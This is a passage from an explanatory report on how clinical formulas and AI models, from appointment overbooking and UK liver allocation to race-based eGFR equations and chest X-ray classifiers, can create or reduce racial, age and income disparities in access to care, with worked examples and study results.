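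In Florida, the widely used LACE index predicted that 21.3% of Black patients would return to the hospital, but only 17.1% did. For White patients, it predicted 14.8%, and 13.9% returned. A hospital that used this score to allocate help would appear to give Black patients some extra priority.

But readmission data only count patients who go back to hospital. A patient who gets worse at home and doesn't return counts as a success, and as a false alarm if the score had flagged them. Wang and colleagues warn that error rates like these can reflect gaps in care and differences in how people use it. Black patients were also readmitted more often, which could by itself lower their false negative rate, as in the lung cancer example. The study is good evidence that the direction of a gap varies from one tool to another, but weaker evidence that White patients are losing care they need.

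### Overbooking patients who may not come

Appointment scheduling can treat groups unequally even when a clinic's predictions are accurate. Some patients miss their appointments, so clinics book two people into the same slot and hope that only one arrives. A model predicts how likely each patient is to come, and a second program uses the predictions to build a schedule, aiming to minimize a combined measure of patients' waiting, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime. The schedule that does this best puts the patients least likely to come into the shared slot or the one right after it.

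Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, give an example with five patients and four half-hour slots. One patient is booked in the first slot, two in the second, and one in each of the last two. Suppose the patients in the second and third slots each have a 60% chance of coming, and all appointments run to time. If both patients in the second slot come, one waits half an hour and the patient in the third slot also starts late. On average, the patients in the second slot would each wait 9 minutes when they come, the patient in the third about 11, and the last patient about 6. The first patient would never wait.

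When a clinic schedules patients by their predicted risk of missing an appointment, a racial group that misses more appointments will get more of the slots with long waits. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. They found that the leading scheduling method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Low-income patients miss more appointments in general, and Black patients in the United States are more likely to have low incomes. A Black patient who always attends can still get a slot with a long wait, because the model may base its prediction partly on his postcode or employment status.

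Shanklin and colleagues compare four remedies that Samorani's team tested:

- Giving every patient the same predicted chance of coming removed the gap in waiting times, but made the schedule 14% less efficient.
- Removing social and economic details, such as postcode and marital status, left a gap of 10% and cost 4% in efficiency. A patient's past missed appointments still carried some of the same information.
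- Keeping the predictions but telling the scheduling program to minimise the wait of whichever individual patients would wait longest left a gap of 8%, also at a cost of 4%.
- Telling the program to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest left no significant gap and cost only 1%.

The remedy that explicitly used race worked best, without making the predictions any less accurate. The unfairness came from the clinic's goal of finding the cheapest schedule regardless of who had to wait, not from its predictions. A hospital that audited only the accuracy of its predictions for each race could therefore find nothing wrong and still have the 30% gap.

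*External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* reports a test of a model that predicts missed appointments at 12 community clinics in Texas, where the electronic records system generates the predictions automatically. The test measured accuracy and calibration by race and ethnicity, which is useful but would not detect unequal waits. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a similar model that a rural US health system trained on 1.26 million appointments. Its inputs include patients' ethnicity, language and postcode, and it can recommend up to two overbooked slots per doctor per day. Whether this disadvantages anyone depends on whom the clinic puts in those slots.

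The 30% comes from schedules the researchers built from the clinic's data, not from waits measured at the clinic. A longer wait is worse service rather than lost access, unless the patient has to leave for work before seeing the doctor or gives up on the clinic afterwards. Shanklin and colleagues think the problem could reinforce itself, with patients who have had bad experiences missing more appointments and so getting worse slots, but they don't measure this.

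According to Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI*, health facilities began asking to replace their old scheduling method with the new one. The magazine belongs to the university where Samorani works, and these requests don't show that the facilities adopted the new method.

### Age and the UK's liver transplant score

Since 2018, a score has determined who is offered a liver transplant in the UK, and the dispute about it concerns age. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, most livers from brain-dead donors are offered through a single national list, which ranks patients by how much they would gain from the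 available organ.

The ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* One model estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another estimates survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two estimates over the next five years.

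The five-year limit can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a gain of one year. A 62-year-old would live for two years without it and four with it, a gain of two, so the older patient gets the liver. Over the following decades, the younger patient might have gained 20 years and the older one ten, but the score doesn't count anything after year five. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, five-year survival is a proxy that misses more of the benefit for younger patients than for older ones.

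Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. According to agediscrimination.info, a website on age discrimination, younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60 as a result. About 700 people are waiting for a liver at any time.

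The 156-day figure comes from real patients, unlike the 46.5% in the care management audit or the 30% in the scheduling study. It does not by itself show that younger patients are worse off than equally sick older ones, because patients of different ages have different liver diseases, and those in less danger can safely wait longer. A fair comparison would be between patients whose livers are failing equally badly and who differ only in age. Attia and colleagues used modelling to examine how the score ranks patients of different ages.

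There is also a serious argument for the scheme. Attia and colleagues report that after its introduction, death rates became equal across the age range and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Death rates were unequal under the old system, so the scheme may have removed one inequality while creating another. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes the simulation behind the policy, which compared the old system with ranking by need, by usefulness and by benefit. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life across the population.

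According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by saying that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. That is a reasonable defence of ranking patients by benefit, but it doesn't settle how many years of benefit to count. With a ten-year limit, the scheme would still rank patients by benefit and would probably move some younger patients up the list, although predictions that far ahead are less reliable. NHS Blood and Transplant has since formally reviewed the scheme and is working on resulting changes, which it says are meant to ensure that no patients are disadvantaged. The scheme matters to many patients, since NHS Blood and Transplant counted 9,909 new NHS registrations for a liver in its first 90 months.

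### Organ-failure scores in pandemic plans

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US states and hospitals had plans for deciding who would get a ventilator or an intensive care bed if there were not enough. Many of these plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives up to four points for each of six organ systems. More points mean a higher risk of death. To save as many lives as possible, the plans generally gave lower priority to patients with high scores. A patient therefore loses out if the score makes him look too ill, whereas in the nurse programme he loses out if it makes him look too healthy.

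The kidney points are the clearest way for a racial gap to arise. They depend mainly on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. A patient gets one point at 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, two at 2.0, three at 3.5 and four at 5.0. In the care management audit, records showed kidney failure in 7% of Black patients and 3% of White patients. Average creatinine was 0.98 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients.

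Suppose two patients have equally severe pneumonia, and each has seven points from organs other than the kidneys. One has had kidney disease for years, and his creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL adds three points, for a total of ten. If the plan reserves first priority for people with eight points or fewer, he doesn't qualify, even though his pneumonia is no worse than the other patient's.

This ranking might still be right if the aim is to save lives, because long-standing kidney disease can make pneumonia more dangerous. But if Black patients with ten points die less often than White patients with ten points when both get full treatment, the score is miscalibrated and the plan wrongly moves Black patients down the list.

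Researchers can check this by simulating rationing. They take the records of patients who received full treatment and work out whom a plan would have turned away. Records from a hospital that had rationed ventilators would be harder to interpret, because refusing a patient a ventilator could make the score's prediction come true, as in van Amsterdam's radiotherapy example.

One possible remedy is to leave creatinine out of the score, but creatinine can reveal sudden kidney failure, which is a real sign of danger. Another is to count only the rise above a patient's usual level. That would spare the man with long-standing kidney disease his three extra points, if the hospital knew his usual level. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have no earlier blood test to compare with.

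## What happened when race was removed from clinical formulas

The equations doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys or lungs work are short formulas, not AI, but they come with evidence that is very hard to get for a commercial risk score. In 2022, the United States changed how transplant hospitals score kidney patients. The old and new formulas are both public, and national records show who joined the waiting list and who got a kidney before and after the change.

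### One patient under two equations

The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. It averages about 116 for people in their twenties. The rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories calculate an estimate, called eGFR, from age, sex and creatinine, the waste product that also determines the kidney points in the SOFA score. In the US, waiting time largely decides who gets the next kidney for transplant, and a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or lower.

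In 1999, researchers introduced an equation that raised the estimate for Black patients. They justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call a misconception. The US kidney institute, NIDDK, still lists the multipliers for reference in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. An early version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.212, and the 2009 equation multiplied it by 1.159. The replacement, published in 2021 and set out in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, has no multiplier for race. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, the two equations are:

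2009: eGFR = 144 × (creatinine / 0.7)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if she is Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.7)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012

For a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine of 2.8, the 2009 equation gives 21 if she is Black and 18 if she is not, so she qualifies for waiting time only if she is not Black. The 2021 equation gives 19 regardless of race, so she qualifies either way.

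Under the old multiplier, a Black patient's reported eGFR reached 20 only when the figure before multiplying had fallen to about 17.3. If that figure was falling by two points a year, she would start building up transplant waiting time about 16 months later than a White patient with identical test results.

The 2021 equation is not always the more accurate of the two. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* compares several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. Some use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on race. The table gives the median error of each equation in eGFR points.

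| Equation | Black people | Other people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C, 2012, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| Both markers, 2021, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Removing race from the creatinine equation more than doubled the gap between Black people and others and reversed its direction. The new equation does better on another measure. Under the old one, 85% of estimates for Black people and 90% for others were within 30% of the measured value, and under the new one the figure is about 87% for both. Neither comparison is conclusive near the transplant cut-off, because only 14 of the 579 Black people in the data had a measured rate below 30.

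Deleting the multiplier without refitting the rest of the equation makes the error larger. In the same data, the 2009 equation without the multiplier underestimated Black people's kidney function by 7.1 points. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports using that version because Black people make up a small share of European populations, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes.

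### Giving back lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, barred hospitals from using any eGFR that included race. This didn't help Black patients already on the list with a late starting date. So a second rule, in force from January 2023, required every kidney transplant programme to search its Black candidates' records for an old blood test that gave an eGFR above 20 when race was included and 20 or below when it wasn't. The OPTN would then backdate the patient's waiting time to that test.

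According to *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024), 13,528 patients had received a correction to their waiting time by early January 2024. The median correction added 1.7 years, a quarter added more than about 2.9 years, and the largest added 21 years. Of these patients, 2,867 had already received a transplant.

The two rules started about five months apart, so their effects can be roughly separated. According to HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*, 6,629 Black patients joined the list in the first six months after hospitals had to drop race, compared with 6,605 before, and the number of transplants also hardly changed. The correction had barely begun during those months. Six months is a short time, and some hospitals had switched earlier (the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied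 did so in November 2021), so this comparison may miss some effects of the new equation. Still, the larger changes came after hospitals began backdating.

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before July 2022 with the two years after. The share of new Black candidates who joined the kidney transplant waiting list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Their chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%.

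That last figure is weak evidence on its own, because Asian candidates' chance of a transplant rose by just as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although nobody had corrected their waiting times. Something else evidently raised transplant rates in the same period.

*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison. It tracked monthly transplant rates among 166,099 adults over 14 months on either side of the January 2023 rule, adjusting for differences between patients, including insurance, diagnosis and earlier time on dialysis. The rate rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waitlist fell over time, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates after the rule took effect. The correction therefore seems to have changed who received kidneys, with no measurable effect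 on who died waiting. However, most patients who received the correction were still on the list, and an effect on deaths could take longer to appear.

The largest study so far, led by Rohan Khazanchi, covered 181,314 candidates, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). It ran to June 2025. By then, more than 21,000 Black candidates had received waiting-time credit, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the rule and then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect from a one-off correction, because the people it moved to the front of the queue get their kidneys first and the queue then settles. The rate rose for patients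 listed before dialysis and for those listed after it, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*.

The transplant rate for patients of other races did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who was not involved, took this to suggest that the policy had not harmed them. That is uncertain, because each donated kidney goes to one person, and moving 21,000 people up the waiting list moves others down.

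Growth in total transplants may have hidden what other patients lost. In Li's data, transplants rose by 11% overall between the two periods, by 18% for Black patients and by 4% for White patients. Without the correction, some of those extra kidneys would presumably have gone to people of other races. Some people could lose places without undermining the argument for the policy, since those who moved down had been ahead partly because of the old multiplier.

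### Patients without an old blood test

All 230 active kidney programmes confirmed they had reviewed their lists, yet fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit for lost waiting time. Some of the rest had lost no time, but others had lost time and could not prove it. Patients who first learn they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail have no earlier test results to find. Khazanchi also suggested that some hospitals had more staff to search for old results held elsewhere.

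Obayemi and colleagues examined why some Black patients at the Chicago centre, the largest in Illinois, did not receive a correction. The OPTN had identified 274 candidates there, and 109 received one. The hospital could not find a qualifying test result for another 104. Among the other 61 patients, 26 had left the list, 26 had already had a transplant and 9 had died.

The remedy for a biased formula therefore depended on how complete a patient's medical records were. Jesse Schold makes this point in Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*. Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction and that the share varied between centres. Patients with better access to care probably had more old test results, but the Chicago data don't confirm this. Patients there who received credit were similar in insurance,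 education and neighbourhood deprivation to those who didn't, although a sample of 274 patients at a single hospital could easily miss a moderate difference.

In June 2025, an OPTN committee proposed that each programme write down which sources it would search and tell every candidate whether it had found anything (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). The existing rule required programmes to tell patients that corrections were available, but not whether they qualified for one.

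Correcting waiting times doesn't help patients who never join the transplant list, and it doesn't affect access to transplants from living donors. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, found that Black patients had 20% lower odds than White patients of joining the list and 60% lower odds of receiving a transplant from a living donor.

### When a lower estimate takes treatment away

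A low eGFR helps a patient qualify for a kidney transplant, but it can also stop a patient from getting a drug. The kidneys clear many medicines from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or choose another drug when kidney function seems poor.

Suppose a 60-year-old Black man with cancer has a creatinine of 1.4. His estimated kidney function (eGFR) was 63 under the 2009 equation and is 58 under the 2021 equation. If a drug trial accepts only patients with an eGFR of at least 60, he can no longer join. His dose of carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, may also fall. Doctors often calculate the dose by adding 25 to the patient's kidney function and multiplying the sum by a target drug exposure. With a target of 5, his dose drops from about 439 to 413 milligrams, or 6%.

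Whether this harms him depends on how well his kidneys work. The new equation underestimates Black people's kidney function by 3.6 points on average, which could mean too little chemotherapy, but the old one overestimated it by 3.7 points, which could mean a toxic dose. These averages may not apply to him, because the studies behind the equations typically left out patients with cancer, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*. NIDDK recommends measuring both creatinine and cystatin C where possible, especially when a patient is near a cut-off. That would be sensible here, since a second blood test is a small burden compared with a wrong decision about chemotherapy.

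### Lung tests

Lung equations raise the same problem and affect more parts of a patient's life. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the volume predicted for someone of that age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and predicted lower volumes for Black people. The Markup's *Is the patient Black* (2025) reports that this makes it harder for Black patients to get onto the transplant waiting list, because their damaged lungs look closer to normal.

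In a hypothetical example, two men of the same age and height each blow 3.0 litres. The old equation predicted 4.0 litres for the White man and 3.5 for the Black man, so they scored 75% and 86%. A new equation that predicts 3.8 litres for both gives each a score of 79%. If scores below 80% count as impaired, the Black man now has impaired lungs on paper. He may get a diagnosis and treatment he would have missed, and perhaps disability payments. But a surgeon may now think his lungs are too weak for an operation to remove a tumour, and a fire service may reject him. The White man's lungs look healthier than before, so he could lose a payment that required a score below 77%.

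In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), Diao and colleagues projected that the new equations would change decisions about surgery, jobs and disability payments as well as diagnoses. The projections assume that everyone would apply the new equations to existing cut-offs, but doctors and employers could change the cut-offs, many of which they chose with the old equations in mind.

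In 2023, a panel of the American Thoracic Society, the main US body for lung specialists, decided that doctors should stop considering race when they interpret lung tests (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, 2023). Hospitals have been slow to follow. In one coalition against race-based formulas, five of the eight institutions that chose to work on these tests were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

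### Race as a correction for poor records

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson make a serious argument for keeping race in some formulas. A family history of cancer is an important sign of risk, but doctors record it less reliably for Black patients. A blank entry is therefore weaker evidence that a Black patient has no family history, and a model that includes race can adjust for this.

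Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 200 in each group have a parent who had bowel cancer. Those 200 have a 4% risk of the disease, and everyone else has a 1% risk. The records list all 200 family histories in group A but only 100 in group B. Among people with no recorded family history, the average risk is 1.0% in group A and 1.3% in group B, because 100 of the 900 people in group B have a family history that wasn't recorded. A model that ignores the group estimates a risk of about 1.2% for everyone without a recorded history in either group. If a clinic offers scans to people with an estimated risk of at least 1.25%, it will offer them to these 900 people in group B only if the model includes the group.

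Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson compared bowel cancer risk models with and without race, using data from a large study of adults in the American South. Family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants, and the model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. Nobody used the model to offer screening, so the study doesn't show whether access would improve in practice.

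One objection is that race is a crude correction. In the example, 900 people get an offer because 100 of them have an incomplete record, and the model can't tell which 100. Asking everyone about their parents would be better, if the clinic has time and patients know the answer. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues describe a case where developers found a better input. A calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean once used race, and Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of a recommendation for vaginal birth. Long-term high blood pressure explained the difference in risk, and the developers replaced race with it.

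Label bias is a harder problem. If doctors miss more cancers in group B, adding race could make the predictions worse, so a better fit to recorded cancers isn't enough to justify including race. Cancer is a less biased label than spending, because doctors usually find a serious tumour eventually.

Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues oppose formulas that treat race as a biological trait, but support using race to counteract unequal conditions. This distinction is useful for deciding what a formula is for, but not for judging whether its estimates are right. Judging that requires comparing the estimates with a trustworthy measure in each group, as NIDDK did for the kidney equations.

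### What the government's review found

In 2020, the US Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to review the evidence on race and clinical algorithms. AHRQ's *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare*, published in December 2023, covers 58 studies that reported on access to care, quality of care or patients' health. It counts both simple formulas and trained models as algorithms.

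Seventeen of the studies looked at whether an algorithm widened or narrowed racial gaps. Eleven found that the algorithm maintained or worsened the gaps, five that it might reduce them, and one that it had no effect. These counts don't measure what share of all algorithms do harm, because researchers tend to study the ones they already suspect. Four of the 17 studies concerned plans for rationing care in an emergency, and five concerned screening for lung or prostate cancer. None was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the risk of error from study design as moderate or high in all 17.

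Only four of the 18 algorithms in these studies used race or ethnicity as an input, and studies of three of those found that they reduced disparities or could reduce them. The review gives the revised US system for allocating kidneys as an example. But Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues say the important change in that system was to count waiting time from when a patient started regular dialysis, if that was before they joined the waiting list. This rule applies to everyone and doesn't require knowing a patient's race, so the example is weak support for using race as an input.

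Forty-four studies, including three of the 17, tested ways to reduce bias. Twenty-four removed an input, usually race, and 21 concerned kidney function. Most of the studies that removed race from eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, found more diagnoses of serious kidney disease among Black patients, which could lead to earlier referral for a transplant. Some also found that patients might lose access to drugs or clinical trials.

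Only seven of the review's 58 studies used an algorithm to manage patients or reported what happened to real patients, and the rest simulated the effects. The later studies of the kidney correction are valuable because they count actual transplants.

### The position in late 2026

In recent years, more specialties and institutions have stopped using formulas that include race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics decided in 2020 to remove race from all its guidelines. One guideline had rated Black children as less likely to have urinary tract infections, which delayed their treatment.

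The change is incomplete partly because nobody is in charge of it. Doctors, software companies, specialty societies and insurers each control part of how a formula is used, according to the California Health Care Foundation, so a harmful formula can stay in use even after the case against it is widely accepted. Trained models will be harder to fix. Deleting the multiplier removes race from a kidney equation completely, but a model with hundreds of inputs can often infer race from the remaining ones. The care management algorithm was biased even though its developers had left race out.

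Removing race from the data altogether can also distort quality ratings and make past errors harder to correct. In July 2025, the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data it had used to rate dialysis centres by their patients' death rates. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), leaving race and ethnicity out of the calculation could make thousands of centres look better or worse with no change in their care. Patients may use those ratings to choose a centre. The kidney correction also depended on recorded race, which hospitals needed to find the patients whose waiting time the old equation had cut short.

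## Tests of diagnostic models on different patient groups

Image models affect access to care mainly through the illnesses they miss. Patients often need an abnormal scan result to get a biopsy, a hospital bed or an appointment with a specialist. Suppose an emergency department takes 200 chest X-rays overnight, and its only radiologist can read 60 before morning. Software moves the scans it marks as abnormal to the front of the queue. If it marks the scan of a patient with a collapsed lung as normal, the patient may wait until the afternoon. In a hospital that lets the software clear scans it marks as normal without a radiologist's review, the patient may be sent home untreated.

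In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that mistaking one illness for another is usually less of a barrier to care than marking a sick patient as healthy, because the misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may notice the error. They then measured which patients X-ray models wrongly mark as healthy. Their results started a dispute that newer studies have only partly settled.

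### Chest X-rays marked "no finding"

The researchers used three public collections of chest X-rays: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained the same kind of neural network on each collection and on all three combined. Each network received only the images, without the patients' race, sex, age or insurance.

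Each image had labels for about 14 diseases, plus a "no finding" label if it showed none of them. The researchers measured how often the model chose "no finding" for an image labeled with a disease. They call this the underdiagnosis rate, which is the false negative rate for disease of any kind.

In the Boston data, the model missed disease more often in women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and the rates were highest among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. At Stanford, the rates were highest among women and people aged 20 to 40. In the NIH data, by contrast, the model missed disease more often in men and people over 80, but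 the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers study, and few of the test images came from people over 80.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was simply worse at reading their X-rays should have made more of both kinds of error. They call the result bias amplification, because doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups and the model seemed to add further misses. Confirming amplification would require knowing how often the Boston doctors had missed disease in each group, which the dataset doesn't record.

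Two details of the study weaken its findings on race and insurance. The Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, who are not the patients triage software is most likely to send home. The error margins come from training the model five times and testing it on the same patients each time. They measure how much the training runs differed, but not how much the gaps might change with a different sample of patients.

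### The dispute about the datasets

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the experiment could not show whether the models were biased. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, so a single threshold for everyone would produce different error rates. At Stanford, 7% of images of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 9% for Black women of that age. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for White women and 21% for Black women.

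Their other objection is that the labels may be wrong. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick patients, but doctors missed the disease in 20 of those in group B and recorded them as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes exactly will score perfectly, while one that finds all 100 sick patients in group B will seem to have raised 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any such mistakes were in both.

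This is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't easily explain the result. It would make a fair model appear to raise too many false alarms in the underserved groups, but the 2021 models raised fewer. It looks more like the models learned to give these groups lower scores, either from biased labels or because disease really was less common in these groups' images.

The labels were also noisy. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and its "no finding" labels matched radiologists' own annotations only moderately well. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that eight radiologists who read images from 500 patients disagreed at similar rates for every patient group, and concluded that noisy labels were probably not a major cause of the gaps. But radiologists who all overlook the same sign of disease would agree with each other, so low disagreement can't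 rule out biased labels.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critique, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques that year. They had already argued in their original paper that if a model misses more disease in Black patients because the disease is rarer among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage. They also warned against setting a separate threshold for each group, because small groups have too few patients to set one reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies as groups overlap, and people don't always fit one racial category.

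The argument about disadvantage is right for the patient who goes home, but the cause of the gap still determines what a hospital should do. Adjusting thresholds can narrow a gap caused by differences in how common the disease is. If the labels are biased, the hospital has to replace them, which means paying doctors to read the images again.

### How accurate scores can produce all these gaps

The lung cancer example from Coots and colleagues showed that a model can miss people in a lower-risk group more often even when all its risk estimates are right. The same effect can produce the whole pattern in the X-ray study, including the lower rate of false alarms.

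Suppose a model gives each X-ray a probability of disease, its probabilities are correct in every group, and the hospital flags scores of 50% or more. Among 1,000 older patients, 500 score 80% and 500 score 20%. Among 1,000 younger patients, 100 score 80%, 100 score 20% and 800 score 5%. We would expect these results:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 500 | 140 |
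| Sick patients the model misses | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 140 (43%) |
| Healthy patients it flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 860 (2%) |
| Patients marked healthy who are sick | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 900 (7%) |

The model misses sick younger patients about twice as often as sick older ones, yet the younger patients it marks as healthy are much more likely to be healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues likewise found that younger patients had more missed disease and fewer false alarms, but were less likely to be ill when marked "no finding".

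The hospital could reduce the younger group's miss rate to 29% by also flagging younger patients who score 20%. It would then give them priority over older patients with the same chance of disease. That might be worthwhile if early diagnosis helps younger people more, but the miss rates alone don't justify it.

None of this proves that the 2021 models were fair. The example assumes that the scores are calibrated within each group, which the study's comparison of error rates can't establish. Which group has the higher base rate also depends on the disease. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart. If base rates alone explained the differences in error rates, a model should miss enlarged hearts less often in Black patients.

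### What newer X-ray models get wrong

A model can fail a group in two ways. It may be worse at telling the group's sick patients from its healthy ones, or it may do this equally well but give the whole group lower scores, so that fewer patients reach the threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures. They tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine publicly available image programs and used the AUC to measure how well each model separated sick patients from healthy ones.

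Separate analyses of the Boston and Stanford hospitals found no statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups for any of the 117 models. But in Boston, the gap in false alarm rates between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was significant in 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images. At Stanford, it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6.

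Missed disease matters more for access than false alarms do. No racial difference in missed disease was significant within either hospital, but the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease. At Stanford, Black patients had the lowest detection rate in 69 of the 117 models. Among Boston patients under 40, the median detection rate was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. That difference would matter a great deal if confirmed, but the Hispanic group was small.

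The study also shows how easily a test can exaggerate a gap. When the researchers combined data from the hospitals, racial differences in AUC became significant in 40 of the 117 models. One model for collapsed lungs raised false alarms on 34% of images from Asian patients and 11% of images from Hispanic patients. But every Hispanic patient in the test came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so differences between the hospitals may explain some of that gap. Some patients have many X-rays, and treating each image as a separate person makes results look more certain than they are. When the researchers shuffled race at random among patients, this mistake made 52% of the gaps in false alarm rates appear significant. Correcting it reduced the figure to about 5%.

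Gaps in model performance between insurance groups mostly disappeared when Lotfinia and colleagues compared people of similar ages, but gaps between age groups remained. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models differed significantly by age in how well they distinguished sick patients from healthy ones, and changing the decision threshold cannot fix this.

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that if a hospital finds a racial gap, it should examine its threshold before retraining the model. That seems sensible, but they didn't test whether new thresholds would help. Their results also don't show that the models rank patients equally well in every racial group. In Boston, the median difference in AUC was 0.06, but a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant.

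There is some evidence that diagnostic models separate sick from healthy patients less well in some groups. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, Glocker and colleagues tested models at Stanford that detect fluid around the lungs. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. If models give a whole group lower scores, both rates fall, and the changes partly cancel out in this measure. A drop of this size therefore suggests that the models also separated sick from healthy Black patients less well.

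*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared ways of adapting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, to detect eight conditions in the Boston images. The most accurate method overall did not consistently reduce the differences in performance between patient groups.

### A foundation model and three radiologists

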